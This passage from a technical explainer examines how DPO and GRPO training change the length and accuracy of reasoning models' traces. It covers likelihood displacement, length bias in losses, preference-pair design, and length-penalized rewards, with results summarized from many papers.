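In the third row, the model is no more likely to write the preferred response than before, and in the fourth it is about 22,000 times less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the preferred response's probability while the loss keeps improving. The lost probability must go to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not control which ones. This can be harmless if other good responses gain, but in tests where both responses were single words with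 similar meanings, the words with the largest gains often meant the opposite of the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports displacement on test data as well as training data, and names similarity between the two responses as an important cause.

In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems and asked a stronger model to correct its wrong solutions with as few changes as possible. This produced about 4,000 preference pairs in which the two solutions shared most of their text. During DPO, the rejected solutions became much less likely, while the corrected ones stopped becoming more likely. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks went from 46.8% to 46.9%.

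Other training methods did learn from these pairs. SFT on the corrected solutions alone raised the average to 50.5%, and a loss that increased the probability of each corrected solution and decreased that of each wrong one, without comparing the two, raised it to 52.1%. DPO did better than SFT on a test of following instructions, where it raised accuracy from 83.0% to 84.7% and SFT lowered it to 80.0%. Lin and Han conclude that ranking is a poor fit for problems with right and wrong answers. That may be too general, since displacement is most likely with nearly identical pairs like these.

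In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect when the preferred response was the shorter one, tracking 1,000 pairs during training. Both responses became less likely in 75.4% of pairs and both became more likely in 21.2%. The preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, in only 3.4%. Adding an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, improved accuracy on the same pairs.

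### Why length enters the sum

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a longer response contributes more terms to the gap that DPO widens between preferred and rejected responses. Suppose training shifts each token's log-probability by 0.01 on average, up in a preferred response of 2,000 tokens and down in a rejected one of 8,000. The preferred response then adds 20 to the gap and the rejected one adds 80. When developers prefer short traces to long ones, most of the gap can come from making the long trace less likely.

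In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case, in which preferred responses are longer, as they often are in chat data. They argue that the extra tokens inflate the gap for long preferred responses and shrink it for short ones, so training overweights the long ones and the model becomes wordy. To correct this, they count the same number of tokens from each response.

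The term β log(P/P_ref) can also be used to score responses that were not in the training pairs. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that this score has little relation to length on responses like those in the pairs, but that length explains 30% to 46% of the variation in the score on responses the trained model writes. Balancing the pairs for length therefore may not prevent the model from learning a length preference.

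Whether the model learns to prefer longer or shorter text still depends largely on the pairs. For the Olmo 3 Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues built some pairs with a 32-billion-parameter model's response as the preferred one and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's response as the rejected one. The larger model also wrote more, and they found that models trained on such pairs often learned to write longer responses as well as better ones. *SteadyThought* (2026) uses preference training to discourage models from thinking too little, and notes that DPO is sensitive to large differences in length. It builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum and needs no reference model.

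### Three kinds of pair

The four invented attempts from the first section show what a model can learn from different pairs. Attempt 1 reaches the right answer after 2,000 tokens, attempt 2 reaches a wrong answer after 3,000, and attempts 3 and 4 reach the right answer after 6,000 and 9,000.

**Short correct over long correct.** A developer might prefer attempt 1 to attempt 4. Both answers are right, so the label depends only on length, and the pair contains no information about what makes an answer correct. A pair of wrong answers could teach the same preference. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes an experiment that samples two responses to each question and always labels the shorter one as preferred, without using an answer key.

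Training on such pairs can still change accuracy, because stopping sooner can help or hurt. The two traces can also differ in quality, even though their answers match. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality did about as well as DPO on all 16,500, and that the coherence of the steps was a particularly useful criterion for choosing pairs. If pairs are chosen only by length, however, any difference in quality is accidental.

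To favor correct answers over incorrect ones, the developer prefers attempts 1, 3 and 4 to attempt 2. Two of the three preferred attempts are longer than attempt 2, so a preference for shorter responses would rank those two pairs wrongly.

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared right and wrong responses to the same question and found that reasoning models' shorter responses were more likely to be right. Most of the ordinary chat models showed little difference. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that two early reasoning models used more tokens and changed approach more often in their wrong responses. If the right response is the shorter one in 80% of preference pairs, a model that has learned only to prefer shorter responses will rank 80% of the pairs correctly.

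A token budget strengthens this link. If the developer had capped each of the four attempts at 4,000 tokens, attempts 3 and 4 would have been cut off and counted as wrong. Attempt 1 would then be the only preferred attempt, and every rejected attempt would be longer. Two of the three pairs would teach the model to avoid reasoning that would have reached a right answer.

Many developers mix two kinds of preference pair, ranking a short correct response above both long correct responses and wrong ones. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) shortened correct responses to make its preferred traces, and its rejected traces were either less efficient or wrong.

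Pan and colleagues reject a correct response only if it has at least five more steps and 1.5 times as many tokens as the preferred one, and a wrong response only if it has more steps and more tokens. In the invented example, attempt 1 would be preferred to attempts 2 and 4, among others. The preferred response is always shorter, so length alone is enough to rank every pair correctly, even those that compare a right answer with a wrong one. To separate the two lessons, a developer would also need pairs in which the wrong response is shorter. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* describes one scheme that works against this bias by ranking shorter responses higher among correct ones and longer responses higher among wrong ones.

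Developers can also pair a response that includes a trace with one that doesn't, to teach a model whether to think at all.

### Chen and colleagues on overthinking

An early study of overthinking, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024), used preference pairs in which both answers were correct. It reported that QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the first open reasoning models, had produced 13 solutions when asked to add 2 and 3. A solution here is a part of the response that states an answer. On three mathematics benchmarks, when a response from QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 contained the right answer, the first solution already had it more than 92% of the time. Later solutions often repeated earlier ones, and both models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones.

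To train QwQ to stop sooner, Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training question and discarded the wrong ones. They first trained the model to prefer the shortest correct response to the longest. The shortest responses still averaged 2.5 solutions, so they also tried cutting responses off after the first correct solution or after the second. They included the version with two correct solutions because they were concerned that a model trained on single solutions would stop checking its work.

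They compared SFT, DPO and SimPO on the 500 problems of MATH-500:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Solutions per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 93.0% | 2,408 | 3.2 |
| SFT, shortest response | 93.2% | 2,360 | 3.0 |
| DPO, shortest response | 94.0% | 1,930 | 2.7 |
| SimPO, shortest response | 92.4% | 1,872 | 2.5 |
| SimPO, up to first correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 | 1.4 |
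| SimPO, up to second correct solution | 92.8% | 1,331 | 1.9 |

SFT on the shortest responses saved 2% of tokens and DPO saved 20%, so contrasting short responses with long ones made a large difference here. Chen and colleagues chose the last version as their main method. It cut tokens by about 45%, although the paper's text gives 48.6%.

Dividing the table's token counts by its solution counts gives roughly 750 tokens per solution before training and 700 after the main method. Solutions became only slightly shorter, which suggests that nearly all of the saving came from writing fewer of them. This is good evidence that the model learned to stop repeating itself, but these figures show little sign that it learned to solve problems differently.

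Accuracy mostly held up on other benchmarks. It rose from 94.8% to 96.0% on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, and fell from 59.6% to 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the 2024 AIME, tokens fell from 9,481 to 5,155 and accuracy from 46.7% to 43.3%. That is a difference of one problem out of 30, too small to show whether training made the model worse at the hardest problems. When responses ended at the first correct solution, the model solved nine fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500, which hints that some of the second solutions were useful.

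Later work has supported the main result but found more ways the training can fail. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports much shorter outputs with little loss of performance, after training on a small set of pairs filtered by difficulty. The choice of questions seems to matter a lot. *SKIP* (2026) describes taking pairs only from points in a trace where the model gave a right answer after an earlier wrong one. Dropping the requirement for an earlier wrong answer shortened responses further in most cases but significantly lowered accuracy. The paper suggests that the looser rule let in questions too easy to need much thought, and that the model learned "lazy thinking" from them.

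*Think Less, Locally* (2026) uses preference pairs in which both responses begin with the same partial trace. The preferred response then quickly reaches a valid conclusion, while the rejected one continues with the original, redundant reasoning. DPO compares only the continuations, so it teaches the model whether to conclude at that point but does not directly train the reasoning before it.

### Fewer tokens but more steps

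Preferring the response with the fewest tokens does not always mean preferring the simplest reasoning. Pan and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 9,967 mathematics problems and compared the correct ones. The response with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps for only 33.95% of the problems.

Pan and colleagues give the example of adding 147, 264, 189 and 200. One response takes 242 tokens and 13 terse steps, and another takes 348 tokens and six longer steps. They present the second as the more compact chain of reasoning, but it reaches 800 in its third step and uses the other three for checking, so having fewer steps doesn't make reasoning simpler either. In their main results, a step is a block of text between blank lines, so the number of steps partly measures how a model formats its work.

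Pan and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with DPO, building the preference pairs with a rule taken from Kimi k1.5. The preferred response in each pair is the shortest correct one, and the rejected response is either a longer wrong one or a correct one at least 1.5 times as long. On the 2024 AIME, correct answers shortened from 7,346 to 6,144 tokens, but their number of steps rose from 253 to 306. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.3%. Steps also increased on the other three mathematics benchmarks. These token and step counts cover only correct answers, and the set of correctly solved problems changed with training. Across all responses on MATH-500, the number of steps fell slightly, from 146 to 138.

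The same training did much more harm on programming problems, where token use fell by half and accuracy dropped from 31.3% to 17.0%. The training pairs contained only mathematics, so the model had learned to shorten its reasoning even on other tasks where it needed the longer reasoning.

Part of the drop in mathematics accuracy came from DPO itself. When Pan and colleagues added the SFT term and kept the same pairs, accuracy on the AIME rose to 55.8%, slightly above the starting model's. On MATH-500 it was 92.8%, compared with 90.4% for DPO alone and 92.4% for the starting model, and responses were shorter than with DPO alone. A drop in accuracy after training on short responses therefore doesn't prove that the missing text was necessary, because the training may also have made good responses less likely.

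The full method, ChainPrune, merges equivalent steps from different responses to create preferred traces that are short in both tokens and steps. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 93.0% while cutting the average response from 4,621 tokens to 2,643. Three other language models judged the steps and found 58% fewer faulty ones. The total number of steps also fell by 51%, so most of the reduction in faulty steps may be due to there being fewer steps rather than to better reasoning.

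### Training to solve and training to check

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested whether DPO on correct and incorrect responses teaches a model to solve problems, and whether training it to check answers has the same benefit. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and generated training data from 2,000 GSM8K problems. In "forward" training, the preferred response was a correct solution and the rejected response was an incorrect one. In "backward" training, they showed the model a proposed answer, and the preferred response was a check that correctly judged it right or wrong.

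| Model | Problems solved | Own wrong answers it failed | Own right answers it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| After forward DPO | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| After backward DPO | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Forward training raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and training as a checker barely changed it. This suggests that solving and checking are separate skills, at least for this model and amount of training. But the evidence is weak. Nikazad and Ramanujan tested the first two models on 350 problems and the third on 250, so the forward gain is about 12 problems and could be due to chance. They also didn't measure length, so it's unclear whether the preferred solutions taught brevity as well.

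The effect on checking is larger and perhaps more important. After either kind of training, the model caught fewer than half of its own errors, down from about two-thirds. Backward training made it much less likely to reject a right answer, but going by the percentages, it also rejected far fewer answers overall, about 11% compared with 23% before training. Much of its apparent improvement as a checker therefore came from passing more answers. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes a model more confident in its outputs. If so, a model could write fewer doubts and corrections after DPO without becoming any better at judging whether its answers are right.

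### More reliable answers, few newly solved problems

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and DPO at a much larger scale. Its models translate a problem into formal logic, run Z3, a program that checks whether the statements are consistent, and revise their work before answering. SFT trained the models on a teacher model's successful attempts. DPO then trained the SFT model on pairs of attempts. In each pair, the preferred attempt was correct and well supported, while the other had failed or had reached the right answer with weak support.

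Ganguly and colleagues gave each model four attempts at 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. Besides pass@4, they report how often all four attempts were right, which measures reliability. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, were:

| Model | Average accuracy | At least one of four right | All four right | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% | 18,970 |
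| After SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% | 13,700 |
| After SFT and DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% | 12,720 |

DPO made the model more reliable than SFT alone did and shortened its attempts by another 7%, but it barely changed which problems the model could solve. The two versions had 7,213 problems in common that each solved at least once. Only the DPO model solved another 25, and only the SFT model solved another eight. Some of these differences are probably luck, since each model had only four attempts per problem.

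A pass@4 of 99.5% leaves little room for improvement, so this result alone would be weak evidence that DPO adds no new abilities. Ganguly and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 problems from five harder benchmarks, which left plenty of room. As sharpening predicts, DPO raised the share of problems answered correctly in all four attempts from 40.9% to 43.9%, but the share answered correctly at least once rose only from 71.5% to 71.8%.

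The gain in reliability did not require preference pairs. When Ganguly and colleagues replaced DPO with more SFT, using the same amount of computation, the model got all four attempts right on 44.0% of the harder problems, essentially the same as with DPO. Its average accuracy was slightly lower (59.1% against 60.3%), and it got at least one attempt right on slightly fewer problems (70.0% against 71.8%).

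## GRPO with a reward for correct answers only

GRPO learns from attempts the model makes during training, whereas DPO usually learns from pairs that developers collect beforehand. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used a separate scoring model to judge the attempts. For reasoning models, a program usually checks the final answer instead. In the simplest version, a response earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on length, yet reasoning traces often become much longer or much shorter.

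### One training step

For each question, GRPO goes through five steps:

1. Have the current model write a group of responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and later studies often use between 8 and 32.
2. Score each response.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score.
4. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are. This gives the response's advantage.
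5. Raise the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage, and lower it in responses with a negative one.

Suppose six of eight responses are right. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Each right response has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.577, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.732. The eight advantages add up to zero.

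*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for the advantage. If k of N responses are right, each right response has an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and each wrong one has −√(k/(N − k)).

| Right responses out of eight | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
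| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or failure within a group has a large effect. A group of eight responses teaches the model nothing if all are right or all are wrong, because every score equals the average. As a model improves, more of its groups are entirely right. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards both kinds of group and samples more questions to replace them. This was the last of several changes to GRPO tested in the paper on a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, and it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%.

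The original GRPO also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, and that penalty still acts when the advantages are zero. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on four problems it could not solve, its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller penalty. Many later versions of GRPO leave the penalty out, and then maximize:

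objective = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

Here G is the number of responses in the group, Lᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the current probability of token t with its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip function limits how much one batch of responses can change a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, raising a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% doesn't increase the objective any further, so rare tokens become more likely only slowly.

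### Responses that reach the cap

A token cap changes the scores and therefore the advantages. In the invented example from the first section, the model gives right answers after 2,000, 6,000 and 9,000 tokens and a wrong one after 3,000. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, each right response has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. With a cap of 4,000, only the shortest response scores 1, so its advantage is 1.73 and the other three each have −0.58. Training then discourages the reasoning in the 6,000-token response, as it does with DPO pairs built under a cap.

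Yang points out that under a tight token cap, the first difference to show up in the scores is whether a response finished. In *PAEC* (2026), which describes training with a cap of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of responses hit the cap at first, and fewer did later. The paper calls this an implicit selection pressure against very long responses and does not treat length itself as evidence of reasoning quality.

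The model may respond by dropping unneeded text. When Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, words such as "wait" and "actually" appeared half as often per response. Accuracy did not change on problems that the model finished both before and after training.

*DAPO*, however, found that leaving unfinished responses out of the update, instead of punishing them, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. The paper attributes the gain to removing noise, since unfinished responses had been punished whether their reasoning was good or bad.

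A long cap can have the opposite effect. Yang compared 20 released models with their starting models and found that training moves length toward whatever earns the most reward within the cap. ProRL v2 learned to fit its responses into 8,000 tokens. Polaris-1.7B, trained with a long cap, learned to write so much more that it finished less often than its starting model, even at that cap.

### Dividing the loss by length

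The factor 1/Lᵢ in the objective spreads each response's advantage over its tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this makes wrong answers longer. In the group with six right responses, the effect on each token would be:

| Response | Advantage | Per token, if 2,000 tokens long | Per token, if 8,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.58 | 0.00029 | 0.00007 |
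| Wrong | −1.73 | −0.00087 | −0.00022 |

GRPO encourages or discourages each token less strongly in longer responses, so it favors shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are incorrect.

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions and instead divides by a constant, such as the token budget.

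They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO, they kept growing even after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, while accuracy was similar under the two methods. The division by length therefore explains only part of the growth.

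Other researchers dispute how the bias works and how much it matters. Fatemi and colleagues object that the effect of the division is less simple than Liu and colleagues suggest, because a longer response has more terms in its sum as well as a larger divisor. They still reach a similar conclusion, because a negative advantage makes the token that ends the response less likely, so the model tends to continue, while a positive advantage makes that token more likely. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because right and wrong responses roughly balance within a training step.

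*RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes much of the extra length to training on wrong responses. A simpler method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong responses than when trained only on right ones. This fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose models became much briefer after training only on their own correct responses, although the 3,500-token limit on those responses must have contributed.

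Longer wrong answers are weak evidence of this bias, because hard problems take more work and cause more mistakes however a model was trained. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were longer than right ones after GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. But Fatemi and colleagues found the same in Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model. On MATH-500, its right answers averaged 529 tokens and its wrong ones 1,107. Liu and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, because they changed the training objective and kept the rest of the setup the same.

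The *DAPO* team used a different correction, giving every token in the group equal weight to discourage very long responses full of gibberish and repetition. They found that length then grew in a healthier way. But when Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the same change to their own method in *Anti-Length Shift*, responses on the 2024 AIME grew from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%. Equal weighting strengthens both the encouragement of long correct responses and the discouragement of long wrong ones, so its effect may depend on which are more common.

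### Credit for the whole response

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the invented trace that adds up the multiples of 3 is one of six correct responses out of eight, each of its tokens has an advantage of 0.577. The two rechecks therefore get the same credit as the addition that found the answer.

This does not by itself make rechecking more common. If all eight responses include rechecking, the encouragement from the six right ones and the discouragement from the two wrong ones cancel out. But if five of the six right responses include it and only one of the two wrong ones does, the net effect on rechecking, leaving length aside, is 5 × 0.577 − 1.732, or about 1.15. The model will then recheck more often, even if none of those checks changed an answer.

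*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* reports evidence that correct responses do contain more of this text. Its authors trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. As accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose, words related to checking became more frequent both before and after answer emergence. Correct responses also repeated their final answer more often than incorrect responses to the same question. This difference was slight early in training, and the paper argues that GRPO then amplified it.

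The model's answers to one question about the length of a walk show both kinds of checking. Early in training, it converted a time in hours and minutes incorrectly. Midway through, it wrote more and fixed the mistake. Late in training, it gave the right answer, verified it and gave it again.

These observations fit the explanation but don't establish it. Longer responses tend to contain more words of every kind, including checking words. A response that reaches its answer early also has more room to repeat it, so repetition could result from success on easier attempts. A better test is to change how credit is assigned and see whether the extra text disappears.

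### Editing the extra thinking out of rollouts

Dynamic Rollout Editing makes that change by giving the model a shorter version of its own response to compare with the original. The procedure is:

1. Find the point of answer emergence.
2. From there on, add the words "Final Answer" after each sentence in turn and let the model complete the text. Choose the first point at which it gives the same correct answer and ends its trace.
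3. Delete the thinking after that point and have the model write a new visible answer. If that answer is wrong, use an unedited copy of the response instead.
4. Put the originals and their counterparts in one group. A successful edit scores 1, a right response without an edit scores 0, and a wrong response scores −1.

If all four of the model's original responses are correct, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. Adding four successful edits makes the average score 0.5, which gives the edits an advantage of 1 and the originals an advantage of −1, so the group now trains the model to stop.

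The original and its edit begin with the same text, and lowering the probability of that text would discourage the reasoning that found the answer. The method therefore leaves the shared beginning of the original out of the update and penalizes only the thinking that follows. It also relaxes the clipping limit for edited text, because the model was often unlikely to stop where the edit does.

The paper compares this method with ordinary GRPO on three models that already wrote long traces. Averages over three years of AIME problems, a set of science questions and a set of programming problems were:

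| Starting model | Tokens before training | Tokens after GRPO | Tokens after editing | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after GRPO | Accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 | 16,739 | 12,545 | 71.8% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 | 13,365 | 10,572 | 63.6% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 | 13,238 | 10,979 | 80.8% | 78.7% | 79.8% |

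Editing cut thinking by 22% to 28% with little change in accuracy. A length penalty, tested on the same models, cut it by only 2% to 6%. Editing cut less on programming problems, 8% to 17%, probably because the training questions were all mathematics.

On selected 2024 AIME problems, most of the reduction came after answer emergence, and the model repeated its answers less. This supports the idea that credit for the whole response sustains overthinking. When the update also penalized the shared beginning, thinking before answer emergence fell the most and accuracy later declined.

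Some of the saving must also have come from earlier in the trace. The researchers stopped training once the model's whole trace was shorter, on average, than the starting model's text up to answer emergence. For the starting model's traces that never reached the right answer, they counted the full length. The trained model must therefore have been reaching right answers sooner, giving up sooner on problems it failed, or both. Because the editing runs stopped at a target length and the ordinary GRPO runs stopped after 100 steps, the exact difference between them is not very informative.

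### Longer traces on questions the model already solves

Wu and colleagues examined questions that a model answered correctly in every rollout at the start of training. These rollouts have zero advantage, so the reward does not directly push the model to change its answers. The responses still became longer during GRPO, and also when the same starting model was trained with SFT. The same happened on test questions, which the model never trained on, so the growth must have carried over from other questions.

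Wu and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "however" and "verify", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, these words became more common on both easy and hard test problems, especially the hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to hesitate and check on hard questions, where this helps, and then does the same on easy ones. They call the resulting growth in length "length shift".

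This account of how useful behavior turns into overthinking is plausible, but the word count supports it only modestly, because the list also includes common words such as "so", "then", "if" and "let", which would become more frequent in almost any longer response. The growth on test questions is firmer evidence that habits spread between questions, though it does not show that those habits began as useful checks on hard questions.

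In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a control for their method, which trims unusually long responses to questions the model always gets right. The control left out the trimming and capped responses during training at about 8,000 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, where responses could run to about 32,000 tokens, average length fell from 15,498 to 6,879 tokens and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 51.5%. The control used some other changes to GRPO, but none of them rewarded short answers. The starting model's average response was nearly twice as long as the training cap, so pressure to finish within the cap is a likely reason responses got shorter.

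### When traces lengthen and when they shorten

Traces tend to lengthen when the starting model writes little, the questions are hard and the length cap leaves room for longer responses. In Yang's comparison, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B started as a pretrained model that gave short answers. The share of its responses that finished within a 2,000-token budget fell from 98% before reinforcement learning to 65% after. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set makes responses longer until the model solves most of the questions.

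Responses tend to get shorter when the starting model already writes long traces, especially if many exceed the length cap. Question difficulty also affects length. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three small sets of AIME problems that a reasoning model solved between 16% and 38% of the time. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, both with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. They argue that responses tend to get shorter when the model sometimes solves the training problems and longer when it persistently fails.

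In GRPO, this second effect requires at least one correct answer in the group, because the advantages are all zero when every answer is wrong. Their clearest demonstration that length grows on problems the model always failed used PPO, where a wrong answer can receive a negative reward even if every other answer is also wrong.

Longer reasoning can help. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) reports that as responses grew during training, they covered more distinct reasoning states and accuracy improved. However, the share of states that were distinct tended to fall, so the added text was increasingly repetitive. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), average length and accuracy correlated at 0.87 across ten training runs of one model and 0.97 across six runs of another. The paper notes that longer reasoning might cause the higher accuracy,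 better training might cause the longer reasoning, or one change in the model might cause both.

Liu and colleagues found evidence that the growth of responses during training may not reflect a new ability. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained, already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such reflections more often, but responses with them were not necessarily more accurate.

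Shorter traces are just as ambiguous. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that learned from ordinary GRPO to answer questions about audio with almost no reasoning, because terse answers were enough to earn the reward. Responses can get shorter because a model has stopped repeating its checks or because it has stopped reasoning, and if the training questions are easy enough, the reward can be high in both cases.

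## GRPO with a reward for shorter answers

When the reward depends only on correctness, changes in length are a side effect. Developers who want shorter traces can include a length term in the reward, so that a short correct response scores higher than a long correct one. The model can then learn even from questions it always gets right.

### Ranking correct answers by length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct ones:

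reward = 1 − α σ((L − μ) / s)

L is the length of the response, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct responses to the same question. σ is the same function as in DPO's loss, so its value lies between 0 and 1. The constant α, also between 0 and 1, sets the penalty's strength. A correct response earns between 1 − α and 1, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. The formula compares lengths only among correct responses to the same question, so it does not penalize responses to hard questions for needing more tokens than responses to easy ones.

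Their training method closely resembles GRPO. It subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward, but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table applies this method to the four invented attempts from the first section, with α at 0.2, and then shows what would change if the wrong answer, at 3,000 tokens, were also right.

| Tokens written | Advantage with one wrong answer | Advantage with all four right | All four right, with GRPO's division |
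|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 1.10 |
| 3,000 (the wrong answer) | −0.90 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 6,000 | 0.29 | −0.03 | −0.43 |
| 9,000 | 0.23 | −0.08 | −1.43 |

If one of the four answers in a group is wrong, training encourages all three correct ones, including the longest. When all four are correct, they earn the same correctness reward, so only length affects which ones training encourages.

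The model therefore mostly learns brevity from easy questions. If it answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all eight responses are correct in about 66% of groups, compared with only 0.4% for a question it answers correctly half the time.

The last column shows why Arora and Zanette left out the division by the standard deviation. Doubling α doubles both the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay almost the same. They calculated that if the rewards in an all-correct group are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest response has an advantage of √3, or 1.73, whatever the value of α. In ordinary GRPO, a correct answer has a smaller advantage, 1.00, when half the group is right. When they trained with the division, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell sharply.

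### Results on easy and hard problems

Arora and Zanette trained for only 100 steps. Each step used 32 questions with eight responses to each, so the run went through the 3,200 training questions once. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, tested with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, were:

| Model | GSM8K (easy) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
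| α = 0 (no length penalty) | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

With α at 0.1, traces became 50% shorter on GSM8K, 30% shorter on MATH-500 and 17% shorter on the AIME. The savings were largest on easy problems, as one would expect given the all-correct groups. A strong penalty also reduced accuracy most on easy problems. With α at 0.4, accuracy fell by about 10 points each on GSM8K and MATH-500 and by 4 on the AIME. The AIME has only 30 problems, and its scores do not fall steadily as α rises, so the smaller differences there may be due to chance.

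The training removed some text that was clearly unneeded. When Arora and Zanette asked the starting model for 1 + 1, it wrote more than a page about apples, number lines, Boolean algebra, Roman numerals and Euclid. The model trained with α = 0.4 answered in a few sentences.

The row with α at 0 is a control with no length penalty. Reinforcement learning alone accounts for 58% of the tokens saved at α = 0.1 on MATH-500 and 64% on the AIME. A tight cap on response length cannot explain this, because responses in training could also run to about 32,000 tokens. Arora and Zanette suggest that the model shortened its traces because it had never been through reinforcement learning before, or because the training questions were too easy.

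Such a short run probably made the model favor short solutions it could already write, without teaching it new ones. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found such solutions without any training. They kept several partial traces at once and continued the ones the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. On 100 problems from MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. Responses were limited to 10,000 tokens both with and without this method, so some of the gain may have come from finishing more often.

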